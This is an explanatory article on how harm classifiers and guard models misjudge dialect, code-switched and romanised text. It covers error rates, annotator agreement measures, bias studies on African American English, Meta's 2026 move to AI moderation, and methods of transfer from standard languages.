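# Building and validating harm classifiers for dialects with little labelled data

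## What a harm classifier does and why dialects cause errors

A harm classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of text is harmful, meaning that it is hateful, threatening or sexual, encourages self-harm, or breaks the operator's rules in some other way. Social networks use harm classifiers to find posts to remove or send to a human reviewer. Companies that run chatbots use them to screen users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Many recent classifiers are built from large language models, and these are usually called guard models.

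Developers train a harm classifier on texts that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. Most of those texts are in standard English or the standard form of another large language, so the classifier makes more mistakes when people write as they talk at home, use a regional dialect, mix two languages, or use nonstandard spellings. More labelled text from those speakers would help, but very little exists. Developers therefore have to train the classifier on little data and estimate its error rate from perhaps a few hundred trustworthy labels.

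### Scores, thresholds and the two error rates

A harm classifier gives each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores for text that is more likely to be harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags every text that scores above it. The operator decides separately what happens to flagged text, such as deletion, a warning or a place in a reviewer's queue. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 commercial and open guard systems on text from Singapore. They set the threshold at 0.5 for systems that gave a probability, reasoning that most practitioners would use that value. But 0.5 isn't inherently correct, and an operator who worries more about wrongful deletions can set the threshold higher.

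Each decision has one of four outcomes. Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful (the counts are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it fails to flag, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. In medical testing terms, these are one minus specificity and one minus sensitivity, respectively.

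The false positive rate is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong, which in the table is 45 out of 125, or 36%. That share depends heavily on prevalence, meaning how common harmful texts are. If the same classifier, with the same two error rates, screens 10,000 posts of which 100 are harmful, it still flags 80 of the harmful posts but also flags 495 harmless ones, so 86% of its flags are wrong.

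Real figures from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, show the same gap. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta estimated that about one in ten removals was a mistake, and that less than one in a thousand of all pieces of content was removed by mistake. Both can be true because Meta removed less than 1% of all content. The second figure is close to a false positive rate, since nearly everything people post is harmless. Neither figure measures false negatives, because harmful posts that the system missed are not among the removals.

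### Dialect, code-switching and romanised text

A standard language is the codified variety that schools teach and publishers print. A dialect is a variety with its own words, grammar and usage. The standard English sentence "I will go and reserve a table first" might be "I go chope table first" in Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore. "Chope" means to reserve a seat by leaving belongings on it. Singlish is strictly a creole, a language that grew out of contact between several others, in this case English, Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. But it causes the same kind of trouble for a classifier as Moroccan Arabic, and "dialect" here loosely includes both.

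Code-switching is mixing two or more languages in one conversation or sentence. "Jom makan, I'm so hungry" starts in Malay ("let's eat") and finishes in English.

Romanised text uses Latin letters to write a language that normally uses another script. A Moroccan might type "labas 3lik?" to ask whether a friend is well, using the numeral 3 for the Arabic letter ع, which has no Latin equivalent. Someone else might type "labass alik". There is no official spelling, so the same short phrase can reach a classifier in half a dozen forms. A single message can also contain dialect words and switch into French halfway through, all in Latin letters.

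### A harmless phrase flagged and an insult missed

A classifier learns which words and combinations of words tend to go with a harmful label. If it learned them from the standard language, it can easily fail on a dialect that uses familiar words with different meanings or words the classifier hasn't seen.

Singaporeans who have had a bad day sometimes say they want to "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is the city's metro). Chua and colleagues report that human annotators recognised this as a common way to voice frustration, while most of the guard systems flagged it as serious self-harm. They argue that the systems react too strongly to keywords and too weakly to what speakers mean by them, which would make these flags false positives.

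RabakBench, the test set that this phrase comes from, is inconsistent about whether the phrase is harmful. According to the paper's discussion, a classifier that flagged "Fail exams again confirm jump down MRT track" would be wrong. But language models labelled the test set, and their instructions list that sentence as a case of suicidal thoughts. Some people who write it may also mean it, and speakers of a dialect do not always agree on what is harmful.

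A classifier can also make the opposite error and miss a harmful post. The glossary in the same instructions explains the slang term "bbfa" as a pejorative for an overweight person, with the implication that the person will always be lonely. If someone posted it under a stranger's photograph, a classifier trained only on standard English would miss the insult because it would not have learned the term. "Ceca" is both the abbreviation of a trade agreement between India and Singapore and a derogatory name for people of Indian descent. A model that learned the word from news reports would have learned only the harmless meaning.

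Moving the threshold does not fix this. Raising it until the complaint about exams gets through also lets more of the insults through, and lowering it to catch the insults flags more people who are just complaining. A new threshold can help when a classifier scores everything in a dialect a bit too high or too low, but not when it ranks a harmless sentence above a harmful one, because every threshold that catches the harmful sentence also catches the harmless one.

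Operators also learn about the two errors in different ways. Someone whose post is wrongly removed usually notices and can complain. A missed insult stays up, and the operator learns of it only if somebody reports it and the report reaches a person who understands the slang.

### Why labelled dialect text is scarce

Fixing either error requires native speakers of the dialect to label texts as harmful or harmless. Few people can do this, because a labeller needs to know the current slang and also be trained in the operator's rules. Under the RabakBench rules, for instance, an attack on someone's religion counts as hateful, but an attack on someone's sexuality counts as an insult, because the researchers took their list of protected traits from Singapore's constitution and its guidelines on fair employment. Chua and colleagues say the bottleneck has historically been the cost of manual labelling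 and the need for deep local knowledge. They checked their language models against a set of 50 texts labelled by six trained Singlish speakers.

Large companies have been short of such people too, even for languages with millions of speakers and a long written tradition. In 2018, hateful posts in Sinhala, the majority language of Sri Lanka, spread on Facebook before and during communal violence that reportedly killed three people. A consultancy that Meta hired to look into its role found that Facebook had only two people reviewing Sinhala content, according to *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an article highly critical of the company from APC, a network of digital-rights groups. Dialects without official standing have probably done no better.

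Harmful posts are also rare, so finding them to label takes more work. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16% in late 2025. At that rate, a labeller who drew items at random would have to go through more than 60,000 to find 100 violent ones. The work is also unpleasant, because labellers are looking for slurs, threats and descriptions of abuse, often aimed at people like themselves. Some will reasonably refuse. Chua and colleagues let their annotators opt out of sensitive tasks.

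Labels also go out of date because slang changes quickly, and people who want to get past a filter have a reason to change it faster. A set of texts from three years ago will contain few of this year's insults and may contain words that have since become less hurtful.

Finally, researchers have no access to much of the dialect text that does exist. People use dialect most freely in private chats and closed groups, which researchers generally cannot collect. Platforms delete many harmful public posts, and privacy rules limit what they can share. Researchers who do collect abusive text have to worry that someone will use it to produce more. Chua and colleagues planned to release RabakBench only to people who accept terms of use and can show a research purpose. These precautions are sensible but make it harder for one group to build on another's labels.

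### Meta's move to AI moderation in 2026

These errors matter more when fewer people check automated decisions. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its content rules and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) explained that these vendors are companies such as Accenture, whose staff review posts by hand, and that the new systems are built on large language models. According to Meta, the systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, while its earlier tools covered about 80 languages, and they can adapt to regional slang and code words that change quickly. The 98% figure counts people by the languages they speak, so it presumably includes a Moroccan who posts in dialect as soon as the system handles Arabic, however well or badly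 it handles Moroccan Arabic.

*Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) summarises findings by the Financial Times. By late June, language models had taken over more than half of the review requests that used to go to people, and Meta wanted them to handle 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Insiders told the newspaper that the company was moving too fast, that the models blocked harmless posts, and that Meta did not have adequate measures of how well they performed. Meta rejected the criticism.

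Users can lose their accounts because of a false positive. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the company's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that the only way to appeal was often through more AI. Yet Meta had promised in March that people would make the final decision on such appeals.

In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI systems had trouble with nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) relayed their account and Meta's reply that, in its latest tests, the systems made on average 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 percent more actual violations. The Financial Times had reported the same two figures in June, so Meta had them before the employees' complaint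 about languages became public.

The employees and the company may both be right. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes on a large test, 950 on posts in widely spoken languages and 50 on posts in one dialect. Suppose the AI makes 770 mistakes on the widely spoken languages and 100 on the dialect. Its total is 870, which is 13 percent fewer than the reviewers made, but it makes twice as many mistakes on the dialect. Nobody can work out the error rate for a dialect from an average over all languages, especially when the dialect is a small part of the test. Neither Meta's announcement nor its integrity reports break the errors down by language, let alone by dialect.

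The measured error rate also depends on who decides what counts as a mistake. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta explains that before it deploys a system, it compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. That seems a reasonable check for English. But if none of those reviewers speaks the dialect, they may well misread the remark about the train track in the same way as the AI, and the test would record the AI's decision as correct.

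## Harm as judged by speakers of the dialect

A flag on the remark about the train track is a false positive only if the remark is harmless. Two fluent Singlish speakers can fully understand it and still disagree about whether it is harmless, because "harmful" has more than one meaning. A label may record that a text breaks a written policy, that it offends readers, or that its writer meant to hurt someone. A plain threat usually meets all three criteria. Teasing between friends and jokes a group makes about itself more often meet some but not others.

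### Policy, offence and intent

A reclaimed slur is an insult that the people it targets now use among themselves, out of pride or affection. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, pair two sentences from HateCheck, a public set of English test cases: the harmless "We fought hard for queer rights" and the hateful "That's only natural for a queer like you". They argue that a system should judge what a message does rather than which words it contains. This works for judging intent, but a friendly use can still hurt. PsyPost's *When reclaiming derogatory language goes wrong* describes an experiment in which gay participants' moods fell as much after hearing reclaimed slurs as after hearing hostile ones. Annotators might reasonably label a recording of reclaimed slurs harmful if they are judging offence, but not if they are judging intent. Whether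 a policy treats it as harmful depends on whether the policy exempts reclaimed use.

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) put several of these questions to annotators separately. The researchers chose 100 posts for each of three slurs and gave them to members of the groups that the slurs target. The annotators judged whether the use was derogatory, then whether a moderation system should report the post if its author belonged to the group, and if the author did not. Their answers changed with the author. For posts containing the n-word, the score from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, differed from the share of annotators who wanted a report by an average of 0.42 when they imagined a Black author and 0.14 when they imagined an outsider. A classifier given only the text gives both cases the same score, so it will be wrong about one of them whenever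 the right answers differ.

Some models can use facts about a post's author when these are available. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* reports an experiment in which models were given a written hate speech policy and simulated posts with varying slurs and authors. The larger models' decisions were close to those of 1,854 human participants, though demographic biases remained. Most training sets contain no facts about the author, so annotators have to guess them. Telling annotators which author to assume is better.

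Swearing raises a similar problem, but classifiers seem to cope better with the common kinds. HateCheck also includes both harmless swearing ("That's a great fucking idea") and hateful swearing ("What is it with you fucking women?"). According to Sabadin and colleagues, four models that HateCheck's creators tested handled harmless profanity almost perfectly, but got only about 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed slurs right. They attribute this to the models having seen plenty of harmless swearing in training but little harmless use of slurs. If so, affectionate insults in a dialect should cause trouble too, since few training sets contain them. For example, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* that white Americans may hear "You're a fool" as an insult, while in African American communities it often signals banter. The friend it is said to takes no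 offence, but a stranger who reads the exchange might, so a question about offence has to specify whose offence it means.

Religious advice is harder still to judge, because people can apply the same rule to it and disagree. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled the comments for sexism. The guidelines counted a comment as sexist if it demeaned women, discriminated against them, reinforced stereotypes about them or justified harm to them. The language model GPT-5.6 Terra was given the same definition but flagged religious advice on modesty more readily than the annotators did. Someone who tells women to dress modestly may mean it as sincere advice, but some women will find it demeaning, and readers can differ on whether it "reinforces stereotypes".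 Calling the model's flags false positives means choosing to accept the speakers' reading of the rule, which seems right for a system that will moderate their comments.

Indonesian annotators for *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of hate speech tests for Southeast Asian languages, found that sentences built from the same template, such as one about the government, could carry different sentiments for different targets. They also found that some insults did not translate.

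*Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, distinguishes prescriptive guidelines, which are meant to produce one shared reading of a rule, from descriptive ones, under which annotators give their own views. The RabakBench instructions, with their fixed list of protected traits, are prescriptive. An operator that removes posts probably needs prescriptive labels, because it has to apply one rule to everyone and explain it, but it still needs dialect speakers to say what a post means under that rule. Asking them separately about offence and intent adds two questions per text, and their answers help explain why a label is disputed.

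### Language, dialect and membership of the targeted group

Reading Arabic fluently, understanding a particular dialect, and belonging to the group a text targets are different qualifications for judging harm, but recruiters can easily treat them as one. Someone from Cairo who reads Arabic fluently may miss a joke in Moroccan Arabic. A Moroccan man will probably get the joke, but if it is about women, he is not among the people it targets.

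Bazaid and Zubiaga first recruited annotators by country of residence alone. Some annotators' labels diverged markedly from the rest, including those of a participant with a different nationality. They then required nationality, country of birth and current residence all to match the dialect. Matching by country can still be too loose, as in *SEAHateCheck*, where Indonesian annotators from Jakarta found the word "dan" ("and") too formal for casual writing but those from Surabaya found it fine.

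Members of the targeted group matter as annotators because they have experience of the insults, but they don't all agree. Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement that random answers would produce. Across their questions, alpha was 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Some of the disagreement probably arose because annotators had little to go on, rather than because their values differed. They saw short posts without the surrounding conversation and received no training. In some posts the f-word was British slang for a cigarette. Still, a developer who recruits only one member of a group can't assume that other members would agree with that person.

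### African American English

Most of what researchers know about dialect and harm labels comes from studies of African American English, a variety with its own grammar that is common among Black Americans. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two collections of tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000, that crowdworkers had labelled. They used a program to estimate, from each tweet's words, the probability that it was in African American English. In the smaller collection, this probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive".

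The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection predicted "offensive" for 46.3% of the African American English tweets that crowdworkers had not put in that class, against 9.0% for tweets in white-aligned English, meaning wording typical of areas with mostly white residents. It classified as harmless 7.9% of the white-aligned tweets that crowdworkers had labelled hateful or offensive, but only 1.1% of the African American English ones. Its overall accuracy was higher on African American English, 94.3% against 87.5%, which is possible only because crowdworkers had labelled the great majority of those tweets offensive. A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier served the dialect well and missed its tendency to flag it.

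These rates are also calculated as if the crowdworkers' labels were correct, so they don't count any banter that both the crowdworkers and the classifier mistook for abuse. A later section shows how to calculate the effect of wrong reference labels.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. They ran the classifiers on tweets from users whose wording was typical of Black or of white areas. One classifier predicted that 17.3% of the Black-aligned tweets were offensive, against 6.5% of the white-aligned ones. Feminist and anti-racism activists, chosen for their presumed expertise, had labelled another of the datasets, but the classifier trained on it still classified Black-aligned tweets as sexist nearly twice as often as white-aligned ones (2.3% against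 1.2%).

Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so the percentages are flag rates, not false positive rates. Part of the gap could come from real differences in how often each group used abusive words. Davidson and colleagues tested this by comparing tweets that contained the same word. Most gaps shrank, and some reversed. Among tweets with a common spelling of the n-word, one classifier flagged 57.8% of the Black-aligned tweets as hateful, against 64.5% of the white-aligned ones. Other gaps persisted. Among tweets with the b-word, another classifier flagged 7.4% of the Black-aligned tweets as hateful, against 2.7% of the white-aligned ones. The two 2019 papers support each other but are not fully independent, because they share two datasets and a method of detecting dialect.

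Sap and colleagues also tested a simple remedy on 1,351 tweets. Five crowdworkers judged each tweet under each of three conditions, with different workers in each condition. In the first, workers saw only the tweet. In the second, they were also told its likely dialect, and in the third, they were instead told to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

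| Information given | Offensive to you? | Could offend anyone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Likely race of author | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Telling workers the dialect reduced "yes" answers to the second question by about nine percentage points. The drop on the first question was smaller and not statistically significant. The wording of the question had a larger effect. Workers who saw only the tweet were nearly 16 points more likely to say it could offend someone than to say it offended them.

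The lower figures may be more accurate, but the experiment measured only how far the labels moved. It had no reference labels from speakers of the dialect, and about three quarters of the workers were white. Some workers may have stopped mistaking dialect for abuse, and others, as the researchers acknowledge, may have excused real abuse because they did not want to seem prejudiced. Naming the dialect in the instructions is worth doing because it takes almost no effort, but it doesn't give workers who don't speak the dialect a speaker's understanding of it.

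In a follow-up, *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked why annotators differ. In one study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found anti-Black posts, a strong correlation of −0.57. People with higher scores also rated posts in African American English as slightly more racist, but that correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English, which surprised the researchers.

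That last result compared annotators by race, and many Black Americans don't speak African American English, so it may not count against recruiting speakers of the dialect. Dorn and colleagues recruited by dialect instead, and had three African American speakers and nine non-speakers label the emotions in 875 tweets. Both the non-speakers' labels and the models' predictions tracked profanity more closely than the speakers' labels did. For tweets dense in the dialect, the reference labels used only the speakers' judgements. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, had a false positive rate for anger of 60% on those tweets, compared with 25% on general American English. This is better evidence about fluency than a comparison by race, although anger is not the same as harm and three people are a very small panel.

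Comparing average scores can also miss differences between groups, because two groups with equal averages can still object to quite different posts. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) analyses a large hate speech dataset in which annotators reported their race. White annotators gave an average score of 0.07 and other annotators 0.03, on a scale where individual scores typically varied by more than 2 points. The study looked for differences between the groups in the kinds of wording that went with high scores.

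Newer systems show the same bias. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers during training, were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences for texts in African American English. Törnberg (2026) found in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* that 18 of 19 language models used in place of human annotators rated messages in African American English as more toxic than messages with the same content in standard English.

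### Cohen's kappa

Dataset builders usually report how far their annotators agreed, often as Cohen's kappa. Suppose two annotators label 100 texts:

| | B: harmful | B: harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: harmful | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| A: harmless | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 90 of the 100 texts. But each labels 85% of the texts harmless, so they would often agree by chance. If each assigned labels at random in those proportions, the expected agreement would be 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745. Kappa is the agreement above that level divided by the maximum possible above it, which gives (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61.

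Kappa depends heavily on how common harm is in the sample. Suppose the annotators had both said harmful on one text, both said harmless on 89, and disagreed on the other ten, with each calling five of them harmful. They would still agree on 90 texts, but chance agreement would rise to 0.887 and kappa would fall to 0.11. In the crowdworker experiment of Sap and colleagues, 76% agreement on whether a tweet could offend anyone gave a kappa of 0.48, while 74% agreement on whether it offended the worker gave 0.30.

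Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently from Cohen's kappa and falls less when one label dominates. In the two invented examples it would be 0.87 and 0.89. Bazaid and Zubiaga report it beside Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's for three or more annotators. The two measures are nearly equal for the Moroccan comments (0.537 and 0.533), about half of which the majority found sexist. They differ more for the Egyptian comments (0.640 and 0.565), about a third of which the majority found sexist. Reporting both measures with the raw counts helps readers avoid mistaking an effect of prevalence for a difference in how carefully the annotators worked.

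Agreement measures cannot detect an error that both annotators make. Kappa in the first example would still be 0.61 if neither annotator spoke the dialect and four of the ten texts that both called harmful were jokes. Two non-speakers could reach a kappa of 1 while misreading every joke in the same way.

A high kappa may also mean only that the texts were easy to label. Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *ArabicDialectSafety*, report a kappa of 0.88 for safe and unsafe prompts in standard Arabic and several dialects, but their teams had written the prompts to be harmful or benign. The YouTube comments, which were not written for a study, had a kappa of 0.53.

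A low kappa is just as hard to interpret on its own, because slips, different standards and unclear instructions all reduce it. Bazaid and Zubiaga checked for slips by adding comments with obvious labels and repeating some earlier comments. Every annotator was at least 95% accurate on the obvious comments, and annotators kept their original label 93.4% of the time on the repeated ones. If slips were random and equally likely on every comment, the three annotators would disagree on about a tenth of the comments at that rate of inconsistency, but they disagreed on 34%. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to reflect real differences in judgement. Some of it is a difference in strictness, since one Moroccan annotator labelled 33% of the comments sexist and another labelled 55%.

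### Majority vote, adjudication and the spread of opinions

*Web(er) of Hate* counted how dataset builders turn several opinions into one label. For 48 datasets they used a simple majority, for 27 they brought in additional annotators, for eight they held meetings, and for nine they discarded the disputed texts. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that models make more of their errors on comments that divide the annotators, so discarding such comments makes a test easier than real moderation.

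A majority vote takes little work, anyone can reproduce it, and speakers have no chance to persuade each other. It always gives an answer when three speakers label a yes-or-no question, but not when there are only two and they disagree. It suits a prescriptive policy, where a lone dissenter has often made a mistake. But it can systematically overrule the person best placed to judge. Each panel in the Arabic sexism study had two men and one woman, so the woman's label made no difference whenever the men agreed.

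Some disagreements between annotators don't matter when a classifier only decides whether to flag a post. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found disagreement on 48.7% of 15,383 posts in the English dataset HateXplain. In 42.6% of the disputed posts in its test set, every annotator chose either "hate speech" or "offensive", so their labels lead to the same decision if the operator flags both.

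Adjudication means settling a disputed label through discussion or a decision by a senior annotator. In Zaghouani and colleagues' project, about 11% of the examples needed one or the other. Adjudication is easiest to justify with two speakers, because it may be the only way to reach a single label and the discussion can reveal slang that one of them didn't know. It can also expose a gap in the policy. But the more confident speaker may win, or a team leader's opinion may become the label for the whole dialect. Adjudication also misses errors that all the speakers share, since nobody discusses a text on which everyone agreed. Discussing a few agreed texts as well would help a little.

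The remaining option is to keep every annotator's opinion, which seems to improve training only modestly. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained classifiers on the majority label, on the share of annotators who said "sexist", and on each annotator's labels separately. Scores against the majority label barely changed. Training on shares brought predictions closer to the annotators' judgements on disputed comments but made them somewhat worse on unanimous ones. Classifiers trained on shares or on separate labels did not reliably predict which comments annotators would dispute.

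Three opinions are also weak evidence of what a whole community thinks. If 40% of a dialect's speakers would call a text harmful, three speakers drawn at random will all call it harmless about 22% of the time.

The case for keeping the spread of labels is stronger in an audit sample, the texts set aside to measure errors. Individual labels let a developer work out the majority later, but can't be recovered from it. The rule for combining labels can also change the measured error rate a lot. In the first kappa example, 10 texts are harmful if both annotators must say so, and 20 if either is enough. A classifier that flags only the 10 agreed texts has a false negative rate of 0% under the first rule and 50% under the second. With two or three speakers, it is worth having each label the texts alone and saving those labels before they discuss the disputed texts. The developer can then report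 the error rate on the adjudicated labels alongside the rates under the two rules.

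## Transfer from the standard language

Having several speakers label every text produces trustworthy labels but few of them, and a classifier usually needs thousands. Most developers therefore start with existing labels in the standard language, or in a related one, and try to make them work for the dialect. Researchers have mostly studied this approach, called transfer, between separate languages such as English and Italian. Transfer should be easier between a dialect and its standard language because they share far more words than English and Italian do, except where the shared words mean different things.

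### Subwords, vectors and contexts

A modern text classifier starts as a language model pre-trained on huge amounts of unlabelled text. During pre-training, a program hides some of the words in a sentence, the model predicts them, and the program adjusts the model to improve its predictions. XLM-R, the model used in several of the experiments below, was pre-trained on text in 100 languages.

The model works on subwords, which are frequent strings of letters from a fixed list. A word that isn't on the list is split into pieces that are on it. The Singlish "choped" (reserved) might become "chop" and "ed". The "ed" correctly suggests a past-tense verb, but "chop" wrongly suggests cutting.

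Each subword then gets a vector, a list of numbers, which the model adjusts to fit the surrounding subwords. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, even if spelled differently. If people write "chope a table" in the same sort of sentence as "reserve a table", and the pre-training text contains enough of both, the two phrases should get similar vectors.

To turn the model into a harm classifier, developers add a final layer that converts a text's vectors into a score, then train the whole model on labelled texts, a second stage called fine-tuning. A dialect text whose vectors are close to those of a standard sentence with the same meaning will get about the same score, even if none of the labelled texts were in the dialect. Transfer fails when the vectors capture the wrong meaning, or when they capture the right meaning but speakers of the dialect judge it differently.

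### Applying a multilingual model unchanged

The cheapest method is zero-shot transfer, which fine-tunes a multilingual model on the standard language and applies it to the dialect without further training. It needs no dialect labels.

Studies of transfer mostly report F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful texts that the classifier catches. It equals 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives). The invented classifier in the first section, with 80 true positives, 45 false positives and 20 false negatives, has an F1 of 71%. Macro F1 is the average of this score and the F1 for the harmless class, and for this classifier it is 84%. Neither figure alone is enough to calculate the false positive rate.

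In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) fine-tuned a separate version of Meta's open model Llama 3 on hate speech in each of 14 languages and tested every version on all 14. The English version had a macro F1 of 78 on French, 74 on Spanish and 69 on German, while the versions trained on those languages scored 90 or more. The Urdu version did as well on Hindi (85) and Bengali (79) as the versions trained on them. The Chinese version scored only 38 on Arabic. Grammatical similarity between two languages predicted good transfer better than the other factors the researchers measured, but the correlation was only 0.46. The datasets also came from different platforms and followed different labelling rules, so some of the low scores may reflect differences in those rules rather than in the languages.

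Swearing in harmless text can cause false positives when a classifier is transferred between languages. Nozza (2021) gives the example of an Italian complaint about a broken washing machine that ends with "porca puttana". The curse literally means "pig whore", so a classifier trained to detect misogyny in another language may flag the complaint as misogynistic. Nozza concluded that such taboo exclamations strongly limit zero-shot transfer.

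Training on every language that has labels can raise scores on some languages and lower them on others. When Bokaei and colleagues pooled all 14 datasets, the score rose from 90 to 95 on Spanish but fell from 80 to 64 on Persian, from 79 to 66 on Bengali and from 78 to 62 on Malay. Taking the same number of texts from each language barely helped Persian (67) or Malay (63). Pooling only languages that had transferred well to one another gave better scores, with 83 on Persian and Bengali and 80 on Malay. The researchers chose those groups using scores on the same tests, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated. Still, the results suggest that a developer working on Moroccan Arabic should add labelled Algerian text before German.

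### Translating the training data

Another option is to translate labelled texts into the dialect and train on the translations. This requires a translator that can write the dialect, and many translation systems offer only the standard language. If a developer asks for Moroccan Arabic and gets standard Arabic, the translations only add more standard Arabic training data.

Translation can also make the label wrong. A threat may become a mild complaint but keep the label "harmful". Ant Group's *SingGuard* (2026) used language models to re-check every translated training text against the original policy, and discarded those whose meaning no longer matched the intended type of harm. This check catches threats that have become too mild, but it is less likely to catch wording that no speaker would use, because the checking model may not know the dialect either.

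In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) combined translated training data with zero-shot transfer to build a classifier for 100 languages. They first translated a set of harmful prompts into all 100 languages, ran the translations through XLM-R, and averaged the resulting vectors for each language. A standard clustering algorithm sorted these averages into eight groups. They picked one or two well-resourced languages from each group, 13 in all, including English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili. They then translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into the other 12 and fine-tuned XLM-R on the originals and translations together. The idea is that training on Hindi should also help with Marathi, because XLM-R represents the two similarly.

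CREST was tested on 11 languages for which it had no labelled training data. The larger version's average F1 over six benchmarks ranged from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese, compared with 86.3 in English. These averages are a poor measure of false positives because at least two of the benchmarks, HarmBench and StrongReject, contain only harmful requests, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100 on them. JBB-Behaviors is a better test of false positives because it has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics.

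| Language | Average F1, six benchmarks | F1 on JBB-Behaviors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 86.3 | 78.1 |
| Galician | 86.1 | 77.9 |
| Javanese | 86.3 | 74.9 |
| Thai | 84.7 | 68.6 |
| Hausa | 83.9 | 71.5 |
| Icelandic | 82.6 | 74.4 |

The Thai score is poor, because flagging all 200 requests in JBB-Behaviors would give an F1 of 66.7. CREST would get the Thai score if, for example, it flagged 77 of the harmful requests and 47 of the harmless ones. The smaller version scored lower than flagging everything would, in both Thai (62.4) and Hausa (66.4).

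XLM-R's pre-training included all 11 "unseen" languages, so the model lacked only harm labels for them. The non-English versions of the six benchmarks were all machine-translated, so they test English ideas of harm in other languages. The larger model scored only 56.8 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a benchmark written with local norms in mind. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that this result illustrates the weakness of relying on translation.

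### Translating the incoming text

A developer can instead keep the classifier in English and translate each message before scoring it. This needs no new training, and the translator only has to understand the dialect, which is easier than writing it. The drawbacks are that every message needs an extra step and that any meaning the translator misses is lost. For example, the English classifier would treat a word-for-word translation of "jump down MRT track" as a suicide threat, and it would not recognize "bbfa" if the translator left it unchanged.

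In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) translated text from 17 languages into English and then classified it for toxicity. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. In 13 of 16 languages, the best combination of translator and English classifier had a higher AUC than the best off-the-shelf classifier that read the original text. Picking the best of many combinations favours translation a little, but translation still did better in 12 of the 16 when the researchers used the same multilingual classifier on the original and translated text. Seven languages had a classifier trained on the same kind of text as the test, and translation did better than that classifier in only three of them.

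Translation helped most in languages with plenty of text on the web and good translation systems. Bell and colleagues warn that translation could therefore widen the gap between well-served and badly served languages. Their Arabic test consisted of tweets in Levantine, the dialect of Syria and its neighbours, but they measured how well resourced the dialect was by the 57.8 million web documents listed under Arabic as a whole. This kind of measure can make a dialect with little text of its own look well resourced.

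Language models used as translators may also refuse to translate abuse, which is the text that matters most here. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on translation examples reduced refusals in every language, but it improved harm detection in only 11 of the 17, mostly the better-resourced ones. An operator could treat a refusal as a sign of harm and flag the message, but only if refusals can be recognised reliably. Annotators checked Levantine outputs that an automatic detector had marked as refusals and found that only 40% were.

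### More pre-training on unlabelled dialect text

Unlabelled dialect text is usually much easier to find than labelled text. In continued pre-training, developers run the same hidden-word exercise on unlabelled text before fine-tuning, so that the model learns vectors for dialect words from the contexts in which speakers use them. The method needs a large collection that is mostly in the dialect. The classifier still needs labelled examples, because continued pre-training teaches the model what words mean but not which content an operator's rules prohibit.

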